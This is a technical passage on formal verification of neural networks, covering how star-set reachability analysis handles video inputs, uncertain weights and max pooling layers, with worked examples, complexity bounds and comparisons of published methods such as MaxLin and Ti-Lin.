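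Most branches contain a ReLU, which complicates adding the branch's output to the original input. If the analysis over-approximates the ReLU, the output may have extra predicate variables and constraints. The program then has to give the original input zero generators for the new variables and use the longer predicate for the sum. If the analysis splits the set into cases instead, the program has to add each case only to the part of the original input that satisfies the same constraints. *Data-Driven Nonconvex Reachability Analysis using Exact Multiplication* (2025) handles a similar problem for constrained polynomial zonotopes, a representation that also allows products of variables. Each variable has an identifier, and matching the identifiers before adding two sets preserves the dependencies between them.

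Tumlin and colleagues tested NNV on MNIST-ResNet-8, a small residual network for handwritten digits. NNV verified all 25 test images at each of four pixel bounds from 1/255 to 8/255, using a fast over-approximation. The running time rose from 6.13 seconds at the smallest bound to 34.94 seconds at the largest. Since the time an affine pass takes does not depend on the bound, the increase must come mostly from the other steps.

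### Video and volumes

The same proof applies to arrays with more dimensions. A VolumeStar, also known as a VideoStar, has an anchor and generators of size h × w × nc × F, where F is the number of frames in a video or slices in a medical scan. VeriVITAL's *ImageStar & VolumeStar* gives the same rules for three-dimensional convolution and average pooling as for the two-dimensional versions, except that a filter or pooling window also extends across several frames.

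Tumlin and colleagues tested the method on a classifier of four-frame videos made from MNIST digits. Every pixel of every frame could change by up to 1/255, 2/255 or 3/255, and the time limit was 30 minutes per video. At each bound, NNV verified 7 of 10 videos, in an average of 36 to 38 seconds. The other three were undecided because of over-approximation rather than the time limit. Ten short videos are too few to show how the method would perform on ordinary footage.

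Memory quickly becomes a problem, even before the first layer. If every pixel of an MNIST digit varies, the set has 784 generators with 784 numbers each, or about 615,000 numbers in total. Four such frames have 3,136 generators with 3,136 numbers each, or about 9.8 million, so four times as many pixels take sixteen times as much memory.

Varghese, Wicker and Lomuscio (2026), in *Hybrid Robustness Verification for Spatio-Temporal Neural Networks*, argue that independent changes to every frame are also unrealistic. A sticker on a road sign, for example, stays in view from one frame to the next. They therefore allow constraints that force chosen pixels in different frames to change by the same amount. A VolumeStar can express this with one generator per pixel position, which has a 1 at that position in every frame. This reduces the number of generators from 3,136 to 784.

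Tying the frames together can also make the result much tighter. Suppose a filter subtracts a pixel in one frame from the same pixel in the next, and each pixel can change by up to ε. The output can change by up to 2ε if the pixels change independently, but it doesn't change at all if they change by the same amount, because the generator becomes 1 − 1 = 0.

Varghese and colleagues compute exact output ranges for the first convolution, then use bounds that take less computation for the rest of the network. They report up to 1.7 times the certified accuracy of existing methods. They decided against zonotopes because a zonotope for a video starts with roughly one generator per input value. Tied frames reduce that initial number, but later layers still add more generators.

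### Uncertain weights

So far the weights have been fixed, but a deployed network's weights may differ from the trained ones, because storing them with fewer bits rounds them and hardware faults can alter them. *ModelStar* (Zubair, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to weights that can take any value in an interval.

For a single fixed image, they can use the same algebra with the roles reversed. Suppose the weights of a layer are W + α₁M₁ + … + αₘMₘ, where each Mⱼ marks the weights that αⱼ affects. Write W ⊙ x for the layer's linear operation on x, which may be a matrix product or a convolution. The output is then

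W ⊙ x + b + α₁(M₁ ⊙ x) + … + αₘ(Mₘ ⊙ x).

This is affine in the predicate variables, so it describes a star exactly. Uncertain biases add similar terms. Suppose the image in the example is fixed at α = 0 and the top-right weight of the filter is 1 + ω, with −0.1 ≤ ω ≤ 0.1. This weight multiplies the pixels 4, 2, 0 and 1 in the four windows, so the outputs are 1 + 4ω, 2 + 2ω, −3 and 1 + ω. Because the filter uses the weight at every position, its uncertainty affects three outputs, whereas the uncertain pixel affected only one.

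Now let the disturbed pixel vary as well. The top-left output becomes

(1 + ω)(4 + α) − 2 − 1 = 1 + α + 4ω + αω.

The product αω is not affine, so no ImageStar in the variables α and ω can represent this output exactly. A verifier can replace the product with a new variable τ between −0.2 and 0.2, which covers every value αω can take. The true output ranges from −1.2 to 3.6, but the new formula allows values from −1.6 to 3.6. The lower bound is too low because it combines α = −2 and ω = −0.1 with τ = −0.2, although αω is +0.2 at that point.

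The same difficulty arises when two layers have uncertain weights, even if the image is fixed, because the second layer multiplies the predicate variables from the first by new ones. ModelStar is therefore exact only for a single input and one perturbed layer. Layers before the perturbed one do not affect exactness, since a single image remains a single array even after ReLU or max pooling. Later affine layers preserve exactness, but later ReLU layers add over-approximation in the experiments.

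For the general case, Zubair and colleagues prove a bound on the number of generators in the over-approximation. If the input star has m generators, the layer has q uncertain parameters and its output contains n numbers, the products create up to mq generators. Their algorithm replaces these with at most n generators, one per output number, so the total is at most m + n + q. Each replacement covers the full range of its output number but does not preserve how the outputs vary together.

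Zubair and colleagues use the same replacement of generators to shrink exact sets that are too large to store. The first layer of one digit classifier has 802,816 weights but only 1,024 outputs. Each weight in a fully connected layer affects only one output, so 1,024 generators are enough and the set stays exact. In a convolutional layer each weight affects many outputs, so the replacement loses information. They tested a network with five convolutional layers on 20 digits, perturbing all the weights of one layer at a time. For the first two layers, whose sets they kept exact, they verified every image with perturbations of up to 0.5% and 0.2% of the layer's range of weights. For the other three, where they replaced the generators, the limits were about 0.05%, 0.04% and 0.03%. They attribute most of this drop to the replacement.

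Even with over-approximation, ModelStar verified all 200 test digits at some perturbation sizes where an earlier method verified none. In this test, all the weights in two adjacent layers of a fully connected network were uncertain. ModelStar is slow on large networks. When the team perturbed the weights in the first fully connected layer of VGG19, a deeper version of VGG16, by 1% of their range, the analysis took an average of 120 minutes per image.

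## Max pooling by exact case splits

Max pooling replaces each window of pixels with its largest pixel, separately in each channel. Applying the layer to the anchor and to each generator, as for an affine layer, gives wrong results. With 2 × 2 windows and stride 2, the 4 × 4 example has four windows:

| Window | Pixels | Largest pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0, 4 + α, 2, 3 | 4 + α or 3 |
| Top right | 1, 2, 0, 1 | 2 |
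| Bottom left | 1, 0, 3, 1 | 3 |
| Bottom right | 2, 1, 1, 5 | 5 |

In the top-left window, the largest pixel of the anchor is 4 and the largest pixel of the generator is 1, so the affine rule gives an output of 4 + α. At α = −2 this equals 2, but the window then contains 0, 2, 2 and 3, so the correct output is 3. The rule also gives different answers for the same set of images. Changing the 1 in the generator to −1 leaves the set unchanged, because α ranges from −2 to 2, but the largest pixel in the generator's window becomes 0, so the rule gives a constant output of 4.

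The rule fails because α determines which pixel is largest. For α ≥ −1 the maximum is 4 + α, and for α ≤ −1 it is 3. Each formula is affine, so Tran and colleagues split the ImageStar in two and add one constraint to each part:

```
                    anchor image   generator image   constraints

first ImageStar        4  2            1  0          -1 ≤ α ≤ 2
                       3  5            0  0

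second ImageStar       3  2            0  0          -2 ≤ α ≤ -1
                       3  5            0  0
```

The union of the two ImageStars is the exact reachable set. The second contains only one image, because its generator is zero. The first also contains that image, at α = −1, so the first alone is enough to describe the outputs. The second is still useful because it links this image to every input with α between −2 and −1. If the later layers mislabel the image, all of those inputs are counterexamples.

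In general, no single ImageStar can describe the outputs exactly. Suppose α also changes the pixel in row 3, column 1, from 1 to 1 + 2α. The bottom-left window then contains 1 + 2α, 0, 3 and 1, and its maximum switches from 3 to 1 + 2α at α = 1. This gives three cases:

| Range of α | Top-left output | Bottom-left output |
|---|---|---|
| −2 to −1 | 3 | 3 |
| −1 to 1 | 4 + α | 3 |
| 1 to 2 | 4 + α | 1 + 2α |

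As α increases, the pair of outputs stays at (3, 3), moves in a straight line to (5, 3), then turns and moves to (6, 5). An ImageStar is convex, so it cannot represent this bent path exactly.

### The exact algorithm

A max-point candidate is a pixel that is the largest in its window for at least one image of the set. The top-left window of the original example has two candidates and the other windows have one each. Tran and colleagues' algorithm has four steps:

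1. Pad the anchor and generators with zeros if the layer uses padding, and work out the output size and the starting position of each window.
2. Find the max-point candidates of every window in every channel.
3. For each window with one candidate, copy that pixel's values from the anchor and all the generators to the corresponding output position. Put the other windows on a list.
4. Go through the list. At each window, replace every ImageStar produced so far with one new ImageStar per candidate.

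In step 4, the case for candidate p requires p to be at least as large as every other candidate q. Each comparison defines a half-space, so it adds one linear constraint to the predicate. When p is the disturbed pixel and q is the pixel with value 3 below it, the constraint is −α ≤ 1. The program then copies p's anchor and generator values to the output position.

A window with k candidates produces k cases. Each case adds k − 1 constraints, which require one candidate, p, to be at least as large as each of the others. These constraints make p the maximum of the whole window. The program does not have to compare p with the non-candidate pixels, because the window's largest pixel is a candidate in every image of the set.

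All the comparisons use the same predicate variables, so the program can combine constraints from different windows in one predicate. If three windows have two, three and two candidates, the number of ImageStars grows from 1 to 2, then 6, then 12. Each has as many generators as the original. The next layer can process these ImageStars in parallel because they are independent. The over-approximate method keeps one ImageStar but adds predicate variables.

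### Finding the max-point candidates

Solving linear programs for every pixel would take hours on a large layer, so Tran and colleagues search for each window's possible maximum pixels in two stages. They first estimate each pixel's range from the ranges of the predicate variables. If a pixel's upper bound is below another pixel's lower bound in the same window, it cannot be the largest. In the top-left window, the disturbed pixel ranges from 2 to 6 and the others are fixed at 0, 2 and 3. The pixels fixed at 0 and 2 are always smaller than the one fixed at 3, so only that pixel and the disturbed one remain. In the other three windows every pixel is constant, so the first stage finds the maximum without linear programs.

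The second stage uses linear programs to find the exact candidates among the remaining pixels. A pixel is a candidate if some weights satisfy the predicate and make that pixel at least as large as all the others.

This stage removes pixels that remain candidates for the maximum only because the estimated ranges ignore shared variables. For example, the two averages computed earlier, 2.25 + α/4 and 2 + α/4, have overlapping ranges, so the first stage would keep both if they were in the same max pooling window. The solver would reject the second because it could be the maximum only if 2 + α/4 ≥ 2.25 + α/4, which is false for every α.

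The test has to check all the comparisons together. Suppose a window contains 3 + α, 3 − α, 2.9 and 0, with −1 ≤ α ≤ 1. The first stage removes only the 0. The pixel 2.9 is at least as large as 3 + α when α ≤ −0.1, and at least as large as 3 − α when α ≥ 0.1. These conditions cannot both hold, so 2.9 is not a candidate. The window splits into two cases at α = 0.

Keeping a pixel that is not a candidate takes extra time but doesn't make the result wrong, because the extra case contains no images. Missing a real candidate could make the analysis leave out outputs that the network can produce.

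### Ties and empty cases

In the original example, both ImageStars include α = −1. This overlap is harmless because both candidates equal 3 there. Linear programs do not allow strict inequalities, so they cannot assign the tie to only one case.

After a ReLU layer, a window may contain four pixels that are zero whatever the values of the predicate variables. All four meet the definition of a candidate, and splitting on them would create four identical ImageStars. A program should therefore keep only one pixel from each group with the same anchor and generator values.

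Empty cases arise because the program finds the candidates before it splits the set. In the three-case example above, two windows have two candidates each, which gives four combinations. One combination takes 3 as the top-left output and 1 + 2α as the bottom-left output. This requires α ≤ −1 and α ≥ 1, so no image satisfies it. The published pseudocode creates a case for every candidate and shows no test for emptiness, so an implementation has to add one. Without this test, every later window on the list could split the empty ImageStar again, and the following layers would process all the copies.

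Some nonempty cases contain only ties. If the original example uses stride 1 instead of 2, the disturbed pixel falls in two windows, whose pixels are (0, 4 + α, 2, 3) and (4 + α, 1, 3, 0). Both maxima switch from 3 to 4 + α at α = −1. Two of the four cases have 3 as the maximum in one window and 4 + α in the other, so they contain only the image with α = −1. The program can discard these two cases without losing any outputs, because the other two also include that image.

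### Padding

Tran and colleagues' algorithm pads the anchor and generators with zeros. Deep-learning libraries such as PyTorch instead pad the input to max pooling with minus infinity, so that the padding can never be the maximum. The two methods agree if every pixel is at least zero, as it is after a ReLU layer, because a padded zero then can't exceed the largest pixel.

They can disagree when pixels are negative. The convolution in the previous section produced an image with rows [1 + α, 2] and [−3, 1]. Suppose the next layer is max pooling with 2 × 2 windows, stride 2 and a border one pixel wide. Each window then contains one real pixel and three padded ones:

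| Padding | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minus infinity | 1 + α | 2 | −3 | 1 |
| Zero | max(0, 1 + α) | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Zero padding here has the same effect as ReLU. It raises −3 to 0 and forces a split at α = −1, whereas padding with minus infinity requires no split. If the network pads with minus infinity, an analysis that pads with zeros describes a different function, and its proof would not apply to the network. A program can match minus-infinity padding by leaving padded positions out of the list of candidates for the maximum.

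### How many cases one layer can produce

If the output has size h × w × nc and each window contains p₁ × p₂ pixels, there are h · w · nc windows with at most p₁p₂ candidates each. In the worst case, Tran and colleagues' algorithm therefore produces

(p₁p₂)^(h · w · nc)

The first pooling layer of VGG16 uses 2 × 2 windows and has an output of size 112 × 112 × 64, so it has 802,816 windows. In the worst case, splitting produces 4^802,816 ImageStars, a number with more than 483,000 digits. The four windows of the small example allow 4⁴ = 256 combinations, but only two occur. All 256 would occur if the 16 pixels could each vary independently between 0 and 6.

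The worst-case count ignores the number of predicate variables. Tran and colleagues do not give a bound that takes it into account, but one follows from a standard result about hyperplanes. Two pixels p and q in a window are equal when

(v₁(p) − v₁(q))α₁ + … + (vₘ(p) − vₘ(q))αₘ = c(q) − c(p).

Unless all the coefficients on the left are zero, this equation defines a hyperplane in the m-dimensional space of predicate variables, which is a point if m = 1, a line if m = 2 and a plane if m = 3. Let H be the number of hyperplanes from all pairs of candidates in all windows. These hyperplanes divide the space into regions. Within a region, the order of the candidates in each window is fixed, so the same pixel remains the maximum and one affine formula gives the whole output. If the program has removed duplicate pixels, the number of cases is therefore at most the number of regions, not counting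 cases that contain only ties.

Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, cite Zaslavsky's theorem that H hyperplanes divide m-dimensional space into at most

C(H, 0) + C(H, 1) + … + C(H, m)

regions, where C(H, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the H hyperplanes. They use the same argument to bound the number of regions for maxout layers, whose units also output the largest of several affine functions.

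With one generator the sum is H + 1, because H points divide a line into at most H + 1 intervals. The bound is exact in the three-case example, where H = 2 because the switches are at −1 and 1. A 2 × 2 window has six pairs of pixels, so H is at most 4,816,896 for VGG16's first pooling layer. A one-generator ImageStar therefore splits into at most 4,816,897 cases, a number with seven digits instead of 483,000.

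Not every hyperplane matters, because two pixels can change order without either being the maximum. Montúfar, Ren and Zhang (2021), in *Sharp bounds for the number of regions of maxout networks*, find the exact maximum for a single maxout layer. For W units that each take the largest of k affine functions of m variables, it is

C(W, 0) + C(W, 1)(k − 1) + … + C(W, m)(k − 1)^m.

For one variable, this gives 1 + W(k − 1). As α increases, the maximum of several affine functions can only switch to a steeper one, so four pixels allow at most three switches. For the VGG16 layer, the formula gives at most 2,408,449 cases for a one-generator set and about 2.9 trillion for a two-generator set.

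If m is at least W, the formula equals k^W, Tran and colleagues' worst-case count. VGG16 has 150,528 input numbers and the layer has 802,816 windows, so one ImageStar with a generator for each input number cannot produce all 4^802,816 cases. The bound for that ImageStar still has about 240,000 digits, so the hyperplane argument is most useful for sets with very few generators.

The number of splits also depends on the size of the set. A hyperplane that misses the set causes no split, and a set from a small perturbation crosses fewer hyperplanes. If α varied only between −0.5 and 0.5 in the example, 4 + α would always exceed 3 and the layer would not split the set. In Tran and colleagues' experiments, the number of ImageStars in an exact analysis increased with the size of the input set.

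### Growth over several layers

The bounds above apply to one ImageStar entering one layer. Each resulting ImageStar can split again in the next layer, so the bounds multiply. Even for a one-generator set, the number of cases can grow exponentially with network depth.

Montúfar, Ren and Zhang construct networks in which this happens. With one input and two units per layer, each taking the maximum of four affine functions, a single layer can have at most seven regions, but five layers can have at least 7⁵ = 16,807. In their construction, each of the first four layers maps seven separate parts of its input interval to the same outputs, so any switch in a later layer occurs once in each part. The weights are chosen to cause this repetition, so the result does not predict how many cases an ordinary trained network will produce.

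Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Convolutional Neural Networks*, counted the cases for a trained network. They changed the three colour channels of one pixel in a photograph from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 colour images, and computed the exact reachable set of the whole network:

| Largest change in each channel | Output sets | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
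| 0.02 | 42,931 | 48.7 |
| 0.06 | 766,849 | 765.5 |
| 0.10 | 2,722,864 | 2,930.1 |

Making the change five times as large produced 63 times as many sets. These totals include splits from ReLU layers, so they do not show how much max pooling contributed.

Yang and colleagues store each set as a list of its corners and faces instead of as an ImageStar. Their program tests whether a hyperplane divides a set by checking for corners on both sides, without solving any linear programs. In a test on 100 images with a change of up to 0.05 to one sensitive pixel, it decided every case within the one-hour limit per image. NNV's exact analysis decided only eight and ran out of memory on a machine with 128 GB. At a change of 0.01, NNV decided 99 of the 100 images but took about five times as long in total. Storing corners is practical when few variables change, because the number of corners of a box doubles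 with each added variable, from eight with three variables to 32,768 with 15, the average for the smallest brightening attack.

Their splitting procedure also differs from Tran and colleagues'. It compares pixels two at a time and eliminates the smaller, so a 2 × 2 window takes three comparisons and can produce up to 2³ = 8 pieces. Tran and colleagues' algorithm produces at most four, one for each possible maximum. The pairwise procedure can produce more because its comparisons can divide a region in which the same pixel is always the largest.

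Yang and colleagues also offer a faster method that discards some of the cases. It ranks the neurons in each layer by how strongly they affect the output, makes full splits only for the highest-ranked ones, and keeps just one side of each split for the rest. With 1% of the neurons selected, it produced 143 sets in 5.2 seconds for the largest perturbation in the table. This method can find counterexamples, but it cannot prove robustness because it may discard the part of the set that contains a counterexample.

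### Keeping the cases in one formula

Other exact methods describe the maximum with linear constraints and binary (0 or 1) variables instead of listing the cases. The result is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers.

*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) gives a standard encoding for y = max(x₁, …, xₖ). It uses one binary variable δᵢ for each input, an upper bound u on all the inputs and a lower bound lᵢ on each:

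- y ≥ xᵢ for every i;
- y ≤ xᵢ + (u − lᵢ)(1 − δᵢ) for every i;
- δ₁ + … + δₖ = 1.

The last constraint selects one input. For that input, the first two constraints together force y = xᵢ. For the others, the term (u − lᵢ) makes the upper limit on y too loose to matter. In the example, x₁ = 4 + α lies between 2 and 6, x₂ is 3 and u is 6. The upper limits are therefore

y ≤ 4 + α + 4(1 − δ₁) and y ≤ 3 + 3(1 − δ₂).

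If δ₁ = 1, then y = 4 + α, and the condition y ≥ 3 requires α ≥ −1. If δ₂ = 1, then y = 3, and the condition y ≥ 4 + α requires α ≤ −1. These are the same two cases as before, now contained in one set of constraints. *Mathematical Programming Models for Exact and Interpretable Formulation of Neural Networks* (2025) likewise uses one binary variable per pixel and requires the variables in each window to add up to 1.

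The encoding grows in proportion to the number of windows. VGG16's first pooling layer would need at most about 3.2 million binary variables, whereas a list of all its possible cases would be impossible to store. The solver still has to search through the combinations, which takes exponential time in the worst case. But it can often rule out many combinations together by temporarily letting the binary variables take fractional values, which gives an ordinary linear program. If this looser problem contains no counterexample, the solver can skip every combination it covers.

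How well this works depends on how loose the fractional problem is. In the example at α = −2, the encoding above allows y to reach about 4.29 when δ₁ = 3/7 and δ₂ = 4/7, although the true maximum is 3. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) constructs tighter encodings for ReLU and max pooling. Some are "sharp", meaning the fractional problem allows nothing outside the smallest convex set containing the true values. A sharp encoding would allow only y = 3 at α = −2. The paper reports substantially shorter solving times on verification tasks for image classifiers.

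A verifier that supports only ReLU can also handle max pooling exactly. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* rewrites the maximum of two numbers as

max(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + max(x₂ − l₂, 0) + l₂.

The last two terms add up to x₂, because x₂ is never below its lower bound l₂. In the example, the formula becomes max(1 + α, 0) + 3. For four pixels, the method takes the maximum of each pair and then the maximum of the two results. This requires three comparisons, so, like Yang and colleagues' method, it can produce up to eight combinations per window instead of four.

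Hybrid zonotopes include binary variables in the set representation. They extend ordinary zonotopes with binary generators, whose weights can only be −1 or 1, and linear equations that link all the weights. As *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) states, a hybrid zonotope with n binary generators is a union of 2ⁿ convex sets, one for each combination of binary weights, although some of these sets may be empty. One binary generator is enough for the two cases in the example.

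This makes the set compact but harder to analyse. Testing for emptiness and finding a pixel's range generally require solving a MILP, whereas linear programs are enough for an ImageStar. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) likewise notes that hybrid zonotopes encode the network as a MILP and leave the difficult search to the solver.

Zhang and Xu (2025) extend this representation to convolutional networks in *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Hybrid Zonotopes*. They write each pooling window as the maximum of a few affine functions, represent its possible outputs as a hybrid zonotope, and combine the windows with a Cartesian product. The representation grows with the number of neurons, so they can also remove neurons that have little effect on the next layer and add an error range to cover the difference. In one CIFAR-10 network, this reduced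 the first layer from 32,768 neurons to 2,613. They state that the method is exact if it removes no neurons that affect the result and does not approximate any ReLU.

For max pooling, however, the result is exact only if the windows share their variables. An ordinary Cartesian product allows every combination of outputs from different windows. In the three-case example, the top-left output ranges from 3 to 6 and the bottom-left from 3 to 5, so the product includes the pair (3, 5). The network cannot produce this pair, because the first value requires α ≤ −1 and the second requires α = 2. Zhang and Xu avoid the problem for ReLU by recording each neuron's input together with its output, then intersecting the product with the original input set. The same step would restore the dependence between windows for max pooling, but their pooling formula does not include it. They do not mention max pooling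 in any of the networks they tested, so their experiments do not show how the method performs on it.

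## Max pooling with one extra variable per window

Instead of splitting the set, a program can leave the maximum of a window undecided. In Tran and colleagues' approximate method, each window with several max-point candidates receives a new predicate variable β, which stands for the window's maximum. The constraints require β to be at least as large as every pixel in the window and no larger than the window's upper bound, the highest value that any of its pixels can take. In the 4 × 4 example, only the top-left window needs such a variable. Its pixels are 0, 4 + α, 2 and 3, and the disturbed pixel can reach 6, so the constraints that matter are

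β ≥ 4 + α, β ≥ 3 and β ≤ 6.

The result is a single ImageStar with two predicate variables:

```
anchor image     generator for α     generator for β

0  2             0  0                1  0
3  5             0  0                0  0
```

The anchor has a 0 in the top-left position and the generator for β has a 1 there, so that output pixel equals β. The generator for α contains only zeros, because α affected no other window. But α remains in the predicate, where the constraint β ≥ 4 + α links it to the output.

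The published algorithm compares β with all N pixels of the window, including those that can never be the largest. With the upper bound, this makes N + 1 new constraints, or five for a 2 × 2 window. The full predicate for the example is:

```
  α    β         d

  1    0    ≤    2      original constraints
 -1    0    ≤    2
  0    1    ≤    6      upper bound
  0   -1    ≤    0      β ≥ 0
  1   -1    ≤   -4      β ≥ 4 + α
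  0   -1    ≤   -2      β ≥ 2
  0   -1    ≤   -3      β ≥ 3
```

The constraint β ≥ 3 makes β ≥ 0 and β ≥ 2 redundant. As in the exact method, comparing with the candidates alone is enough.

The new ImageStar contains every true output because, for any image in the input set, setting β to the window's actual maximum satisfies all the constraints. This remains true if the program uses a quick estimate of the upper bound instead of solving a linear program, although a higher bound lets in more false values.

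In the worst case, every output pixel needs a new variable. For VGG16's first pooling layer, that means 802,816 new variables and about four million constraints. Both counts grow only in proportion to the layer's size. Each new variable also adds a generator image, which takes memory.

### What the constraints leave out

In the example, the relaxed ImageStar contains the same output images as the exact reachable set, with the top-left pixel ranging from 3 to 6 and the others fixed. However, the relaxation loses the relationship between the output and α. At α = −2 the true maximum is 3, but the constraints allow any β from 3 to 6.

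The area of the allowed region in the (α, β) plane measures this loss. The region lies below the line β = 6 and above the graph of the true maximum, which is flat at 3 until α = −1 and then rises to 6. Its area is 7.5. The convex hull of the graph, the smallest convex region that contains it, is a triangle with corners (−2, 3), (−1, 3) and (2, 6). Its upper edge is β = 4.5 + 0.75α and its area is 1.5. No relaxation that uses a single ImageStar can have a smaller region than the hull, so the published region is five times as large as necessary.

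The extra area matters when several outputs depend on the same variable. In the three-case example from the previous section, α also changes the pixel in row 3, column 1 to 1 + 2α. The bottom-left window then needs its own variable γ, with γ ≥ 1 + 2α, γ ≥ 3 and γ ≤ 5. At α = −2, β can take any value from 3 to 6 and γ any value from 3 to 5, so the relaxed set contains the entire rectangle of output pairs, while the true pairs lie on a bent path inside it.

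Suppose a later layer gives the correct class a lead of 1 + β − γ over its rival. The true lead is always at least 1, so the network is robust on this set. But the linear program for the relaxed set has a minimum of −1, reached for instance at α = −2, β = 3 and γ = 5. This counterexample is spurious because an attacker can choose α but not β or γ, and at α = −2 the network computes 3 for both maxima, which gives a lead of 1.

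Even when the network can produce the output, the solver may pair it with the wrong input. In the original example, it could return β = 6 with α = −2, although only α = 2 gives that output. A verifier therefore has to run the network on the image that α describes before reporting a counterexample.

### A sloping upper bound from ReLU

Rewriting the maximum with ReLU, as some exact methods do, recovers the convex hull in the original example. The maximum of 4 + α and 3 becomes 3 + ReLU(1 + α), where 1 + α ranges from −1 to 3. The usual relaxation of ReLU bounds it above by the straight line joining the ends of its graph, here (−1, 0) and (3, 3). This gives ReLU(1 + α) ≤ 0.75(α + 2), and adding 3 gives β ≤ 4.5 + 0.75α, the upper edge of the hull. Tran and colleagues already use this sloping upper bound for their ReLU layers, but their max pooling rule uses a constant upper bound.

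For the bottom-left window, the same method gives γ ≤ 4 + 0.5α. With both sloping bounds, the verifier can prove that the correct class always leads:

| Upper bounds on β and γ | Possible lead of the correct class |
|---|---|
| Exact maxima | 1 to 3 |
| Constant: β ≤ 6, γ ≤ 5 | −1 to 4 |
| Sloping: β ≤ 4.5 + 0.75α, γ ≤ 4 + 0.5α | 0.5 to 3.25 |

Finding the maximum of a full 2 × 2 window takes three pairwise comparisons. In the original example, only one of them needs a relaxation, because 4 + α is always larger than 0 and 3 is larger than 2. When more than one comparison needs a relaxation, nesting the relaxations can make the result looser than the hull.

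Suppose a window contains the pixels 4 + α, 1 − 2α, 4 and 0, where α again ranges from −2 to 2. The true maximum is 5 at α = −2 and 6 at α = 2. If the program first compares 4 + α with 1 − 2α, the intermediate maximum m lies between 3 and 6. The program then has to relax 4 + ReLU(m − 4), where m − 4 ranges from −1 to 2. The upper line for this ReLU touches the graph only at the two ends of that range. At α = −2, m − 4 is 1, so the line lies above the graph and allows a final maximum of 5⅓ instead of 5. Pairing 4 + α with 4 and 1 − 2α with 0 instead gives the exact upper edge in this example, because the difference between the two intermediate maxima then reaches its smallest and largest values at α = −2 and α = 2.

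Rewriting the maximum with ReLU can also lose precision in a single comparison if the pixels vary independently. Let x₁ and x₂ each range from 0 to 1. Relaxing x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) gives the upper bound (1 + x₁ + x₂)/2, which reaches 1.5 when both pixels are 1. Their true maximum never exceeds 1, so the constant bound gives the correct range here. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) uses the same formula to show that relaxing each ReLU separately can lose precision. A relaxation that takes the convex hull of a ReLU's output together with all the layer's inputs bounds the maximum exactly. The paper extends this result by induction to the maximum of any number of independent inputs between 0 and 1.

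### Linear bounds made for max pooling

Two later methods construct an upper bound for the whole window directly. They come from verifiers that bound each neuron with one lower and one upper linear function, so they don't need to solve linear programs. Below, each pixel xᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ.

Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks*, present MaxLin. It takes the pixel xᵢ with the highest upper bound and the second-highest upper bound uⱼ. Unless xᵢ is always the largest, the maximum is at most

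uⱼ + (uᵢ − uⱼ)(xᵢ − lᵢ)/(uᵢ − lᵢ).

In the example, xᵢ is the disturbed pixel, which ranges from 2 to 6, and uⱼ is 3. The formula gives 3 + 0.75(2 + α) = 4.5 + 0.75α, which is again the edge of the hull. This bound never exceeds uᵢ, the constant that Tran and colleagues use. An ImageStar program could therefore replace the constant with this formula without adding a variable or a constraint. In the predicate above, only the upper-bound row would change, from β ≤ 6 to −0.75α + β ≤ 4.5.

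*Tightening Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Neural Networks via Minimizing the Over-Approximation Zone* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents Ti-Lin, which chooses the linear bounds that enclose the smallest volume when each pixel can vary independently within its range. These ranges form a box, and the average of a linear function over a box is its value at the centre, so the best upper bound is the one with the lowest value there. Ti-Lin's bound equals the true maximum at two opposite corners of the box. Any other valid upper bound must be at least as high at both corners, and therefore also at the centre, which lies halfway between them. In the example, Ti-Lin also gives 4.5 + 0.75α.

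The two methods can differ when several pixels vary. For the two independent pixels between 0 and 1, with the rest of the window fixed at 0, the upper bounds are:

| Method | Upper bound | Both pixels 0 | Both pixels 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True maximum | max(x₁, x₂) | 0 | 1 |
| Constant bound | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MaxLin | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ti-Lin | x₁ + x₂ | 0 | 2 |
| ReLU rewriting | (1 + x₁ + x₂)/2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

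All four upper bounds equal 1 at the centre, so they enclose the same volume, and none is best everywhere. An ImageStar can combine upper bounds because its predicate can hold any number of linear constraints. Requiring both β ≤ 1 and β ≤ x₁ + x₂ gives the convex hull for this window and uses one more constraint than a single bound.

An ImageStar also keeps all the lower bounds, whereas MaxLin and Ti-Lin keep only the one from the pixel whose range has the highest midpoint. In the original example, that pixel is 4 + α. At α = −2, this bound allows the maximum to be 2, although the window contains a 3. The region between their two bounds has an area of 2, compared with 1.5 for the hull.

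### Measured gains

In the MaxLin experiments, Xiao and colleagues changed only the max pooling bounds in each verifier. For each of ten images, they searched for the largest perturbation that the verifier could prove harmless, then averaged the results. On a five-layer MNIST network with pixel values from 0 to 1, the average was 0.0129 with the original bounds of the verifier CNN-Cert, 0.0182 with an early version of Ti-Lin and 0.0271 with MaxLin. This was MaxLin's largest gain, and the running times were similar. On a network for Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64 × 64 colour photographs, the average with MaxLin was 66% larger than with CNN-Cert's bounds but only 4% larger than with Ti-Lin's.

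MaxLin's gains over 3DCertify, which searches through possible upper bounds for each window, were mostly small. MaxLin improved on it by 40% on one network and by at most about 6% on nine others, and was slightly worse on the remaining one. 3DCertify also took up to five times as long.

The Ti-Lin experiments instead counted how many images a verifier could prove robust at a fixed perturbation. For an eight-layer network and 99 MNIST digits perturbed by up to 2/255, the verifier DeepPoly proved 38.4% of the digits robust with its own max pooling bounds and 77.8% with Ti-Lin's. An attack found counterexamples for 1% of the digits, so many of the unproved ones may also have been robust.

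Xiao and colleagues also tested both methods in α,β-CROWN, which can split ReLUs into cases. On a five-layer network, it proved 9.1% of the digits robust with its own bounds, 68.7% with MaxLin and 85.9% with Ti-Lin. On a seven-layer network, none of the three versions proved any digit robust.

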